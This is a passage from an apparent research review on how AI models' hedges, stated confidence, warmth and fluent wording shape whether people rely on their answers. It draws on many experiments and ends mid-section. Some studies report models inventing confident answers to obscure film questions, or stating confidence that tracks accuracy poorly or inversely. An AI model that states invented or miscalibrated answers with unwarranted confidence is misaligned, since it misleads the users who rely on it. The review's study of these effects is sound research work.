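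The hedges were random, so an unhedged answer was as likely to be wrong as a hedged one, and it made sense to be wary of both. If an assistant hedged mainly when it was wrong, users would do better to doubt the hedged answers and accept the others, which is closer to what the impersonal group did. The experiment therefore doesn't show that assistants should hedge in the first person.

### Would hedges help if the AI were usually right?

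An AI that is wrong half the time makes hedging look better than it would in most real use, because there are so many mistakes for the extra caution to prevent. The figures within each group allow a rough estimate for a more accurate AI. An impersonal hedge raised people's accuracy by 15.2 points when the AI's answer was wrong and lowered it by 11.7 points when the answer was right. If the AI is right on a share p of questions, adding a hedge at random changes accuracy by

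15.2 × (1 − p) − 11.7 × p

percentage points. When p is 0.5, as in the experiment, people gain about 2 points. They gain nothing when p is about 0.57, and when p is 0.9 they lose 9 points. For first-person hedges, which raised accuracy by 8.4 points on wrong answers and lowered it by 3.7 on right ones, the gain disappears when p is about 0.7, and the loss at 0.9 is about 2.5 points.

First-person hedges look better in the comparison between groups. When the AI was right, people who saw these hedges did no worse than the unhedged group. On those figures, the hedges would still add about 3 points with an AI that is right 90 percent of the time. We can't tell from the data which estimate is closer. Both also assume that people would treat a better AI the same way, but they would probably come to trust it more.

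Whether people do better with the AI also depends on its accuracy. By the same calculation, people who saw unhedged answers would have outperformed the group without the AI if the AI had been right more than about 75 percent of the time.

Hedges that appeared only on wrong answers would avoid the loss. Kim and colleagues could not test this because their hedges were random, but Steyvers and colleagues (2025) tested wording that varied with the model's confidence.

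### Hedged, plain and emphatic answers

Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, tested an AI that was always right about factual claims. Each of their 304 participants judged 12 factual claims and 12 opinions from an online debate forum. They rated each one on a slider from 0 (certainly false, or completely disagree) to 100 (certainly true, or completely agree), read an AI response, and could then change their rating.

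A language model wrote each response in three tones without changing the content. Hedged responses used phrases such as "I'm not sure" and emphatic ones used phrases such as "undoubtedly." Plain responses, the model's default, used neither. People moved an average of 10.6 points toward the AI's position after a hedged response, 15.6 after a plain one and 13.2 after an emphatic one. Hedging therefore reduced the AI's influence by about a third compared with the default tone. It also increased underreliance on the factual claims, where the AI was always right. People moved away from the AI's position more often after hedged responses (23 percent of the time) than after plain ones (18 percent).

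Plain responses were better than hedged ones at getting people to change sides, but emphatic responses were not. Wu and colleagues suggest that sounding too sure may make an AI less persuasive. But they compared the plain and emphatic tones only with the hedged tone, not with each other, so the 2.4-point gap between plain and emphatic might be due to chance. They also cite an experiment by Xu and colleagues (2025), in which people trusted an AI more and performed better when it expressed appropriate uncertainty than when it sounded too confident.

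The tone mattered more when people started with a weak belief. If that holds outside the experiment, tone should matter more to the woman with the headaches, whose only evidence is the timing, than to someone with a firm view about office lights.

### When the AI shows a number or a chart

An assistant can also show its uncertainty as a percentage. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 208 people acted as fact-checkers. They saw eight claims, each with an AI's verdict, its stated certainty and two documents of evidence, and could either use the verdict or ask for more research. They used the verdict 62.6 percent of the time when the stated certainty was above 50 percent and 46.5 percent of the time when it was below. The experiment is also a chapter of Jingyi Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

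The 16-point gap is much larger than the effect of first-person hedges on agreement in the medical experiment, but the comparison isn't fair. Each claim came with only one certainty figure, so people saw high and low certainty on different claims, and differences between the claims may explain some of the gap. Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the same answer with a hedge to some people and without one to others. Asking for more research is also easier than committing to the opposite answer, so people may have needed less doubt to reject the AI's verdict.

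Most participants read the evidence too, and 64 percent opened both documents for every claim. Participants used the AI's correct verdicts 73 percent of the time and its incorrect ones 36 percent. A written explanation of why the AI was uncertain did not change how often they used its verdicts.

No one seems to have repeated the medical experiment exactly. The closest attempt, *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026), took eight difficult questions from the same medical dataset and again used an AI that was right on half of them. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The study replaced hedges with visual displays. Its 192 participants saw either no uncertainty information or one of three displays: a bar for the whole answer, a diagram with a number for each step of the reasoning, or red shading on the words where the model's uncertainty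 was highest.

None of the displays made people more accurate, and none significantly reduced how often they agreed with the AI. Shading words raised agreement from 67.4 to 73.0 percent, perhaps because people assumed the unshaded words were reliable. With the diagram, people agreed about as often as before but checked less. They clicked a link for 32 percent of answers, down from 56 percent, and searched the web for 25 percent, down from 34 percent. The bar and the diagram both made people less confident in their own final answers.

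These results are compatible with those of Kim and colleagues, who found that first-person hedges changed the odds of agreement by a factor of only about 1.4. With only 48 people per group, the researchers had designed this experiment to detect a doubling or halving of those odds. The uncertainty figures also came from the model itself, and models are often overconfident when they are wrong. The experiment still shows that information about uncertainty can increase reliance when people treat it as a substitute for checking.

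### Warmth, topic and earlier answers

The same words can have different effects in different contexts. In *REL-A.I.*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) studied this with a quiz game, recruiting 50 new people for each of three experiments. Players saw a question and only the opening words of an AI agent's reply, such as "I'm pretty sure it's…". They could rely on the hidden answer, gaining points if it was right and losing points if it was wrong, or say they would look it up, which left their score unchanged.

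In the first experiment, players relied on the agent about 95 percent of the time when it sounded certain and about 10 percent when it sounded unsure. The difference is so large because players had almost no other information to judge by. In the medical experiment, people could read the whole answer and follow its links, so the hedge probably influenced them less.

Each player met two agents, one that usually sounded certain and one that usually sounded unsure. Both also used moderately confident phrases, and players relied on these about five percentage points more often when they came from the unsure agent. The impersonal group in the medical experiment showed the same pattern, agreeing most with the answers that had no hedge. Frequent hedging may therefore make an assistant's other answers seem more certain than they would on their own. However, 40 percent of players were willing to work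 with the unsure agent again, compared with 74 percent for the confident one.

Players also relied more on a friendlier agent. When it began with "I'm happy to help!", they relied on its moderately confident phrases about 57 percent of the time, compared with about 47 percent for an agent that had only a number for a name. They trusted replies that sounded certain more often when the topic was mathematics (90 percent) than when it was law (83 percent), possibly because they expect computers to be good at calculation.

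*The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) tested warmth in a more realistic setting. Its 199 participants answered six factual questions with a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, and could read its full answers, question it further and search the web. Half had a warm version that used emojis and opened with "Amazing question!" The chatbot's first answer was wrong on three questions, and people with the warm version had about twice the odds of agreeing with those wrong answers. The evidence is only moderately strong. The effect was not significant when the analysis also included the correct answers, and warmth did not reliably make people less accurate.

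If an AI assistant greeted someone cheerfully before saying of their headache, "it could be the lights, but I'm not sure," they might rely on the answer more than they would without the greeting, even though a greeting is no evidence about what causes headaches.

### Do hedges matter in real conversations?

Unlike participants in an experiment, who have to answer every question, ordinary users can ask the assistant for its reasons, look elsewhere or carry on. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined what users did next in 489,283 exchanges from two public collections of chatbot conversations, most of them with ChatGPT and all from before November 2025.

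A language model classified each user's next message as accepting the reply (carrying on without questioning it), checking it (asking for evidence or confirmation), or challenging it (disputing or correcting it). In the 368,644 exchanges where a user responded to a verifiable claim, 28.7 percent of messages checked or challenged the reply. Word lists identified replies that expressed uncertainty.

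After adjusting for topic, model, reply length and stage of the conversation, Biswas and Lin found that users checked replies slightly more often when the replies expressed uncertainty. The ratio of checking to accepting was 1.10 times as high for these replies as for others. If ten users check a reply for every hundred who accept it, about eleven would do so when it expresses uncertainty. The corresponding figure for challenging was 1.04. Replies that suggested checking the answer were associated with more checking (1.23) than replies that expressed uncertainty, although Biswas and Lin did not test whether the two differed.

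The associations varied by topic. In conversations about technical problems, users checked more (1.08) but challenged the assistant less (0.86) when it expressed uncertainty. Users may have less reason to argue with an assistant that has already admitted it could be wrong.

These figures can't establish that hedges cause people to check. Assistants may hedge more on difficult questions, which users would check anyway, and that would make hedges look more effective than they are. But the records leave out any checking outside the chat, so a user who reads "I'm not sure," searches the web and then moves on to another question counts as accepting the reply. In the medical experiment, first-person hedges did prompt such searches, raising the share of questions on which people used their own web search from 23 to 34 percent. The word lists also counted a hedge anywhere in a reply, even one about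 a minor point. The real effect could therefore be larger or smaller than the association suggests.

Differences between users may matter more than the wording. In about one in ten conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, the user checked or challenged more than 70 percent of the replies. Yazan and colleagues found a similar divide in their experiment, where 82 of the 199 participants consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 consulted them for none. Participants who trusted chatbots more were less likely to consult websites, and the accuracy of the chatbot's answer had no detectable effect on this.

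Some users say they would use an assistant's confidence to decide what to check. In interviews for *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), people described a correct answer with low confidence as confusing but acceptable, but said a confident wrong answer would put them off using the system again. It would have that effect only if they found out the answer was wrong.

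## Can people tell right answers from wrong ones by how sure the AI sounds?

People can barely tell right answers from wrong ones by the wording that language models use by default. They do better when the wording reflects the model's internal confidence, but their decisions don't always improve, because someone who learns that an answer is doubtful may still not know the right one.

### When less reliance isn't better reliance

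Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 60 of them right, and users follow 90 percent of its plain answers and 60 percent of its hedged ones. The effect of hedging then depends on which answers the assistant hedges.

| | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Share of followed answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 | 36 | 60% |
| 50 hedges at random | 45 | 30 | 60% |
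| 50 hedges, on 30 wrong and 20 right answers | 48 | 27 | 64% |
| 40 hedges, all on wrong answers | 54 | 24 | 69% |

Suppose hedging 50 of an AI's answers reduces the number that users follow from 90 to 75, whichever answers are hedged. If the hedges are placed at random, users stop following 6 wrong answers and 9 right ones. If 30 of the hedges are on wrong answers, users stop following 9 wrong answers and 6 right ones. Kim and colleagues placed the hedges at random in their medical experiment.

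Even with perfectly placed hedges, users in this example follow 24 wrong answers, because they still follow most hedged answers. Stronger hedges would prevent more of these mistakes, but would also do more harm when attached to right answers. How much harm depends on what users do next. A user who doubts a right answer might lose a few minutes looking it up, or might replace it with a bad guess and end up wrong.

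### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. Researchers sort answers into groups by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight:

expected calibration error = Σ (answers in the group / all answers) × |average confidence in the group − share of the group that is right|

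An error of 0.15 means that confidence differs from accuracy by 15 percentage points on average. Lower is better, but the number doesn't show whether confidence was too high or too low.

The usual measure of discrimination is the area under the curve, or AUC. It considers every possible pair of one right answer and one wrong answer, and asks how often the right one has the higher confidence. By convention, ties count as half:

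AUC = (pairs where the right answer has higher confidence + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one.

The example shows why researchers need both calibration error and AUC. Suppose readers take a plain answer to be 90 percent likely to be right and a hedged one 60 percent. With 50 random hedges, 60 percent of both the plain and the hedged answers are right. The gaps between readers' estimates and actual accuracy are 30 points and 0, which average to a calibration error of 0.15. With the better-placed hedges, 80 percent of the plain answers and 40 percent of the hedged ones are right. The gaps are 10 and 20 points, so the error is again 0.15. But the AUC rises from 0.5 to 0.71, because hedged answers are now more likely to be wrong than plain ones.

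Perfectly calibrated confidence can still be useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, give the example of a model that is right 60 percent of the time and attaches a confidence of 60 percent to every answer. Its calibration error is zero, but its AUC is 0.5, no better than chance, because its confidence is the same whether an answer is right or wrong.

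### What can readers tell from a model's explanation?

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2025) compared how well readers and models' internal confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. They recruited 301 people and used three models that newer ones have since replaced. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

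Participants never saw the model's internal confidence. For the exam questions, this was the probability the model assigned to the letter of its chosen answer. For trivia, the researchers asked the model whether its own answer was true and recorded the probability it assigned to "true." They chose questions from across the range of confidence, so the accuracy in the table isn't what these models would achieve on ordinary questions.

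In the first experiment, 122 people read the models' default explanations.

| | GPT-3.5 | PaLM 2 | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the model's answers | 55% | 50% | 63% |
| AUC of the model's internal confidence | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.78 |
| AUC of readers' estimates | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.59 |

Given one right answer and one wrong one, the model's internal confidence would be higher for the right one about three times out of four. Readers would favor the right one about three times out of five, compared with one in two by guessing. On the exam questions, readers also greatly overestimated how often the models were right. People who rated their own knowledge of a topic highly were not reliably better at judging answers about it.

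The second experiment, with 179 people, varied the model's stated certainty ("not sure," "somewhat sure" or "sure") and the length of its explanation (long, short or none). Long explanations had a median length of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34.

With all three models, each step up in expressed certainty made readers more confident in the answer. Longer explanations also made them more confident, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUC for telling them apart, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when readers saw only the answer and how sure the model was. The extra text may have distracted readers, but the difference could be due to chance.

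When the researchers told a model to sound unsure, it often added reasons for doubt, so the responses differed in more than tone. In one question, a moving cart hits a stationary one and sticks to it, and the right answer is that both then have the same velocity. GPT-3.5 chose that answer, but its unsure version included the objection that the carts might be moving in different directions, which is impossible if they are stuck together. Objections like this, rather than the words "not sure," may have lowered some readers' confidence. Telling a model to hedge may also lead it to produce bad reasons for doubting a good answer.

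### Does it help to match the wording to the model's confidence?

Steyvers and colleagues also estimated what would happen if the model sounded sure only when its internal confidence was high. They reused data from the second experiment, where the wording had been unrelated to confidence, and kept only the trials where the two happened to match. In these trials, readers saw "not sure" when internal confidence was low, "somewhat sure" when it was in between and "sure" when it was high.

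In the matched trials, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones than with default explanations. Both improvements appeared with all three models, though readers' estimates generally remained less well calibrated than the models' internal confidence. This is good evidence that people can use accurate hedges, but weaker evidence about what a product with accurate hedges would achieve, because every participant had also seen many misleading ones. Someone who used a reliable assistant for months might learn to pay more attention to its hedges, or might stop noticing them.

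Matching did not make participants' own answers to the exam questions more accurate. They chose the model's answer 82 percent of the time and were about as accurate as the model (51 percent versus 52 for GPT-3.5, and 45 versus 47 for PaLM 2). When they chose a different answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model's answer was right 39 percent of the time. They knew too little about the subjects to find a better answer, and the experiment didn't reward them for saying they didn't know.

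Hedging could help people more when they have another way to check the answer. If an assistant says the office lights may be causing a woman's headaches, the hedge gives her a reason to work somewhere else for a few days and see whether the headaches stop.

### How good is a model's own confidence?

Hedges that follow a model's confidence can't separate right answers from wrong ones any better than that confidence does. In the studies that Yona and colleagues reviewed, the AUC, a measure of this separation, was mostly between 0.70 and 0.85 for realistic factual questions. They simulated a model with an AUC of 0.71 that gets 25 percent of its answers wrong. To bring the errors down to 5 percent by refusing to answer when unsure, it would have to withhold 52 percent of its right answers. At an AUC of 0.85, it would still have to withhold about 28 percent.

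This is their main argument for hedging over refusing, since a hedge still gives the user an answer. They also propose a more modest standard for hedges, in which "I'm confident" means the model would probably give the same answer if asked again, and "I'm unsure" means it might give a conflicting one. A model could meet this standard and still be confidently wrong, but users would at least learn when its answers are unstable.

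Newer models haven't solved the problem, though some are much better than others. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, an Anthropic model, had an AUC of 0.50 (chance level) on mathematics when it rated its confidence before solving a problem, and 0.79 when it rated it afterwards. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026), most of the models in a June group were overconfident, one by 29 percentage points. In a July group, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. The July models were also up to 12 points more confident when right than when wrong, a larger difference than in the June group.

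An AI's confidence may track its accuracy on one task but not on another. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) tested six leading models on a narrow question about who wrote a text. For five of them, stated confidence was either unrelated to whether the answer was right or tended to be higher when it was wrong. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) compared 15 models on 200 questions and found that the most accurate model wasn't the best calibrated, and that newer models weren't always better calibrated than older ones.

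### What do people and models mean by "likely"?

Assistants usually express confidence in words, so readers have to guess what chance a word like "likely" stands for. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected people's readings of 115 such phrases from earlier psychology studies, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They then had GPT-4o use such phrases while answering science questions, and calculated the value for each phrase that best predicted whether the model's answers were right.

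| Phrase | People's average reading | Value that best fits GPT-4o's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Absolutely certain | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Confident | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

People take "very likely" to be much stronger than "I think," but when GPT-4o used these phrases, "I think" was the better sign that it was right. The fitted values describe how the model used the phrases, not how it would define them. The value of zero for "likely" in particular shouldn't be taken literally, because values are unstable for phrases a model rarely uses, and because GPT-4o chose its phrases from a list the researchers gave it. GPT-4o is also an older model.

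The mismatch can mislead a reader who takes the words at face value. Duan and colleagues scored two models' answers by how confident people, on average, took the phrases in them to be. In seven of eight tests, these scores separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance. The exception was GPT-4o on school mathematics problems, where wrong answers tended to come with more confident phrases than right ones (AUC 0.41, where chance is 0.5). Using values fitted to the model instead of people's readings raised the AUC to about 0.6.

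Models' answers are much closer to people's when someone asks them directly what the words mean. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) asked 19 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, to turn 11 expressions into numbers from 0 to 100. The models ranked the expressions in the same order as people do but usually gave them somewhat higher values. The largest difference was for "possible," which averaged about 51 for models and 37 for people. Some people take it to mean a chance close to zero and others a chance close to 50 percent, so perhaps hardly anyone means 37. If an assistant tells the woman that it's "possible" the lights are causing her headaches, she might take that to mean a remote chance or an even one.

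These results suggest that models can roughly predict how people read the words, but don't reliably use the word that fits their chance of being right. The comparison is loose, since the two studies used different questions and mostly different models.

Numbers are more precise but can also be ambiguous. In the interviews for *When Should I Trust This?*, some people took a confidence percentage to be the chance that the answer was right. Others took it to be the share of the answer that was accurate, or the share that came from the cited source. One person thought high confidence meant the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

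The same researchers showed 5,151 people a single chatbot reply each. Some replies were wrong, such as advice to water a snake plant every day. On a five-point scale of accuracy, people rated right replies at 3.78 on average and wrong ones at 3.63. Among people who saw an indication of the chatbot's confidence, "high" raised the rating by 0.15 points compared with "low," about as much as being right did. The researchers assigned the indications regardless of whether the reply was right, so they didn't help people spot errors.

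### Do confidence labels improve decisions?

People's decisions can improve a lot when confidence labels match whether the advice is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026) ran a judge-advisor experiment in which 184 people attempted 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. A simulated AI suggested an answer to each puzzle, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and was right on 10. The label fit on eight puzzles (high confidence on a right suggestion or low confidence on a wrong one), was reversed on seven, and was medium on five.

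Fregosi and colleagues found that participants' accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on puzzles where the AI's confidence label was high for a correct suggestion or low for a wrong one, and by only 2 points where the labels were reversed. They call the matching labels "well-calibrated," but the result is mostly about discrimination, which is how well the labels separate correct suggestions from wrong ones. This is because they set each label according to whether the suggestion was correct, and no real model could label its answers this well.

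A high-confidence label made people more likely to abandon a right answer for a wrong suggestion. A low-confidence label made them more likely to keep a wrong answer when the suggestion was right. They rejected these correct suggestions more often than they accepted them when the label was low, and the reverse was true when it was high.

Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order, so some of the difference between 20 and 2 points may come from the puzzles. The difference also depends on how many suggestions in each set were right, since adopting a wrong suggestion can't raise anyone's accuracy. Still, a difference this large is unlikely to come only from the choice of puzzles.

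This result seems to conflict with the one for the exam questions, where matching the wording to the model's confidence didn't improve people's answers. One likely reason is that people had much more to gain from the AI on the puzzles. In a pilot study, people working alone solved only about 26 percent of the puzzles, and a high-confidence label gave people a reason to replace a wrong answer with a right one. On the exam questions, people already followed the model most of the time, so more confidence in its right answers couldn't change much.

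Participants greatly undervalued the help they got from labels that fit. Their ratings of the AI's usefulness depended more on whether its confidence was high or low. On a four-point scale, they rated it 2.21 when the label fit and 2.09 when it was the wrong way round, but 2.48 when confidence was high and 1.87 when it was low. Fregosi and colleagues also cite an experiment by Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) in which exaggerating an AI's confidence sometimes made users more accurate. Exaggeration could help when people ignore too much good advice, but it would hurt when the advice is wrong and they can't tell.

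### Displays, warnings and withheld answers

Real uncertainty estimates have been less helpful than scripted labels. In the medical experiment by Villavicencio and colleagues, people who saw no uncertainty information agreed with 83 percent of the AI's right answers and 52 percent of its wrong ones, a gap of 31 points. A display that helped people tell the two apart should widen that gap, but none clearly did. The gap was 31 points with shading on uncertain words, 30 with a diagram of the reasoning and 22 with a single bar for the whole answer. The differences between these gaps could be due to chance.

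The diagram changed which answers people checked. Those who saw it searched the web for 34 percent of wrong answers and 16 percent of right ones. People without a display searched for about 34 percent overall, with no reliable difference between right and wrong answers. Most of the drop in searching therefore seems to have been on right answers, which didn't need checking. The diagram didn't make people more accurate, perhaps because the questions were hard enough that many who searched still got them wrong.

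In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, an earlier judge-advisor experiment, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) compared a simple warning with more elaborate interventions. They recruited 400 people to answer two difficult reasoning questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and to estimate the number of beans in two jars, with advice from GPT-4o. One group saw the ordinary advice. A second saw it with a fixed reminder to verify the information, and a third saw it with red highlights on words to which the model had assigned a low probability. A fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer and had to work out the answer from it.

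The researchers considered only cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer, and calculated an appropriate reliance ratio:

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of unhelpful advice followed

A ratio of 1 means people follow advice equally often whether or not it helps. The results for the LSAT questions are below.

| | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice followed | Ratio |
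|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary advice | 66% | 56% | 1.17 |
| Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 1.62 |
| Highlighted words | 52% | 38% | 1.35 |
| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 1.54 |

All three interventions made people follow unhelpful advice less often, but only the reminder improved the ratio by a statistically significant amount. Highlighting words and withholding the answer also seemed to make people follow helpful advice less often, although those drops could be due to chance.

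The reminder worked best even though it was the same on every answer and so couldn't show people which ones were wrong. It probably worked by prompting people to check the reasoning, which they could do because an LSAT question contains everything needed to answer it. A reminder would probably help less with a medical fact that the reader can't work out.

The evidence for the reminder is also weak. The result was barely significant (p = 0.04), the researchers made many comparisons without correcting for them, and the reminder didn't improve the ratio for the jars. No group was significantly more accurate than the one given ordinary advice. Overall, people got 36 percent of the LSAT questions right alone and 46 percent with advice. They would have gotten 62 percent if they had always chosen correctly between their own answer and GPT-4o's.

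People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had used the advice well. On the LSAT questions, their confidence rose more when they followed wrong advice or rejected correct advice than when they made the right choice. Bo and colleagues found an exception among people who saw the reminder and followed the advice, whose confidence rose less when the advice was wrong than when it was right.

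## Does a fluent answer persuade even when it claims no certainty?

An answer can persuade people without words like "definitely." Suppose an assistant tells the woman with the headaches, "Some LED panels flicker too fast to notice, and the strain builds up through the day, which would fit headaches that start in the afternoon." The assistant doesn't say how sure it is, but she may believe the answer partly because it is specific and easy to follow.

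Fluency is the ease with which people read and understand a message. Psychologists have found that it affects what people believe, usually by a small or moderate amount. It probably makes AI answers more persuasive too, but the main experiments on AI either kept fluency the same or changed it along with other things, so they can't show how much fluency matters on its own.

### Easy reading and repetition

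In *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Judgments of Truth* (1999), Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" on a white background, some in colors that were easy to read and others in colors that were hard to read. People judged the hard-to-read statements true about half the time, as if they were guessing, and the easy-to-read ones somewhat more often.

The usual explanation is that people notice how easily they take in a statement but not why. Outside the laboratory, a statement is often easy to take in because they have heard it before, and most of what people hear repeatedly is true, so ease is a reasonable clue to truth. Christian Unkelbach tested this idea in 2007 by training people on a set of statements in which the easy ones were mostly false. Afterwards, they were less likely to believe a statement if it was easy to read.

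The effect of text color also depends on what people read just before. Hansen, Dechêne and Wänke (2008) found that people were more inclined to believe an easy-to-read statement when it followed hard-to-read ones, but not when all the statements were equally easy to read. An assistant that always writes smoothly may therefore gain less from fluency than Reber and Schwarz's result suggests, unless readers compare its replies with clumsier writing elsewhere.

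Repetition has a better documented effect. Hasher, Goldstein and Toppino (1977) asked students to rate plausible statements for truth on a seven-point scale in three sessions, two weeks apart. The average rating of statements repeated in every session rose from 4.2 to 4.6 and then 4.7, while ratings of new statements stayed about the same. In 2010, Dechêne and colleagues pooled 51 studies of this kind. Repeated statements scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than new ones, and 0.39 higher than the same statements on first hearing. With a difference of 0.49, a randomly chosen repeated statement would have a higher rating than a randomly chosen new one about 64 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent if repetition had no effect.

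Knowing the right answer doesn't fully protect people from the effect of repetition. Fazio and colleagues (2015) found that repetition made people more likely to believe that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots, even if they knew the right word was "kilt." Brashier and colleagues (2020) found that when people rated the truth of a statement the first time they saw it, repetition no longer made them believe claims that contradicted what they knew. Rating the claim this way wouldn't protect the woman with the headaches, because she has no knowledge about office lighting to check it against.

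### Hesitation in speech

Listeners also use hesitation to judge what a speaker knows. In *The Feeling of Another's Knowing* (1995), Susan Brennan and Maurice Williams played recordings of people answering general knowledge questions. Listeners thought an answer was less likely to be right if it came after a long pause or in a rising tone, like a question. But when the speaker gave no answer, a long pause made listeners think the speaker was more likely to recognize the right answer on seeing it.

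The listeners had good reason to take a pause as a sign of doubt, since Smith and Clark (1993) found that speakers pause longer before answers they are less sure of. But a smooth delivery can mislead. Carpenter and colleagues (2013) had a lecturer deliver the same script either fluently or haltingly. Students who watched the fluent version thought they had learned much more than those who watched the halting one, but the two groups scored about the same on a test.

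A chatbot's written replies have no pauses or rising tone. If a language model writes equally smoothly whether it is right or wrong, smoothness gives readers no reason to believe the answer. But people who have learned from human speakers that smooth answers tend to be right may still trust the model's answer more because it is smooth.

### Replacing "I don't know" with an AI's answer

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people in total. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*, and could always decline to answer.

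Some participants had access to answers from Step 3.5 Flash, a language model made by the Chinese company StepFun. The researchers asked about details that people rarely write about online, so that the model would usually invent an answer. Participants who followed it therefore couldn't be sensibly using a reliable tool. The researchers counted blanks, random typing and statements like "I don't know" as declining, and counted a hedged guess such as "green?" as an answer.

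In Study 1a, participants could send each question to the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests. To avoid this, participants in Study 1b saw one of three recorded replies, and the later studies used the same recordings. In Studies 2 to 4, half the participants gained 10 cents for each right answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining. In Study 3, they were reminded of this rule at every question. In Study 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries do in search engines.

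| Study | Payment for accuracy | Declined to answer: without AI / with AI | Answered correctly: without AI / with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a, live AI on request | No | 36% / 6% | – |
| 1b, recorded answers on request | No | 44% / 3% | – |
| 2, with confidence ratings | No | 17% / 1% | 28% / 10% |
| 2, with confidence ratings | Yes | 21% / 2% | 33% / 17% |
| 3, with payment reminders | No | 32% / 2% | 28% / 11% |
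| 3, with payment reminders | Yes | 41% / 8% | 27% / 16% |
| 4, AI answer always shown | No | 35% / 1% | 27% / 7% |
| 4, AI answer always shown | Yes | 39% / 7% | 27% / 14% |

Access to the AI almost eliminated "I don't know" responses in every study, and it made people less accurate wherever the researchers measured accuracy. The AI must therefore have replaced some right answers that people would have given on their own, as well as "I don't know" responses. In Study 2, when no money was at stake, people's average confidence was 29.6 out of 100 without the AI and 75.9 with it, although only 10 percent of the answers given with the AI were right.

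Of the AI's 18 recorded replies, three for each question, two contained a detail that the researchers accepted as correct (a green turtle and a white football shirt). Someone who copied every reply would therefore have been right at most 11 percent of the time. Without payment, people with the AI were right 7 to 11 percent of the time, which suggests that they followed it closely.

### Payment and unrequested advice

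Payment made people somewhat more careful. In Study 2, they asked for the AI's answer on 4.93 of the six questions when money was at stake, compared with 5.44 otherwise. In Study 3, the figures were 4.53 and 5.27. Payment raised the accuracy of people with AI by 5 to 7 percentage points in each of the three studies, even in Study 4, where everyone saw the AI's answer, so people must have rejected more of its answers. But people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it, and the stakes were only a few cents.

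Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. The confidence ratings also fit a simpler explanation, that the threshold stayed the same and people believed they had passed it. Under the payment rule, answering is worthwhile whenever an answer is more than 50 percent likely to be right. Paid participants with the AI reported an average confidence of 73.5, so most of them probably thought it made sense to answer. Their mistake was believing the AI, and under the payment rule they would have lost an average of about 38 cents over the six questions, compared with about 7 cents for people without AI.

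Payment had a small effect on how often people said "I don't know", with or without the AI. The effect was clearest in Study 3, perhaps because of the reminders. The researchers had predicted that payment would do less to restore "I don't know" answers when the AI was available, but they didn't find this in any of the three studies.

These experiments show that access to an AI's answer changes what people do, but they don't show which feature of the answer persuades them. The AI's replies were all short, smooth and nearly free of hedges, and no group saw the same answers in awkward prose, with "I'm not sure" added, or from a human advisor. People may have been persuaded by the fluency, the lack of hedging or a belief that AI is usually right, or they may just have been glad to have something to write down. Marcoccia and colleagues say that later work needs to separate trust, effort and fluency.

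It is also unclear how far the result applies to an AI that is usually right. In July 2026, the researchers put the same questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All three failed to identify the blue Toyota Aygo that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they were often right about the other films. With a better model, people might be right to replace "I don't know" with the AI's answer on most questions.

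### Following wrong answers to reasoning puzzles

People also follow an AI's wrong answers to problems they could solve themselves. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) ran three experiments with 1,372 people, using the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles that each have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

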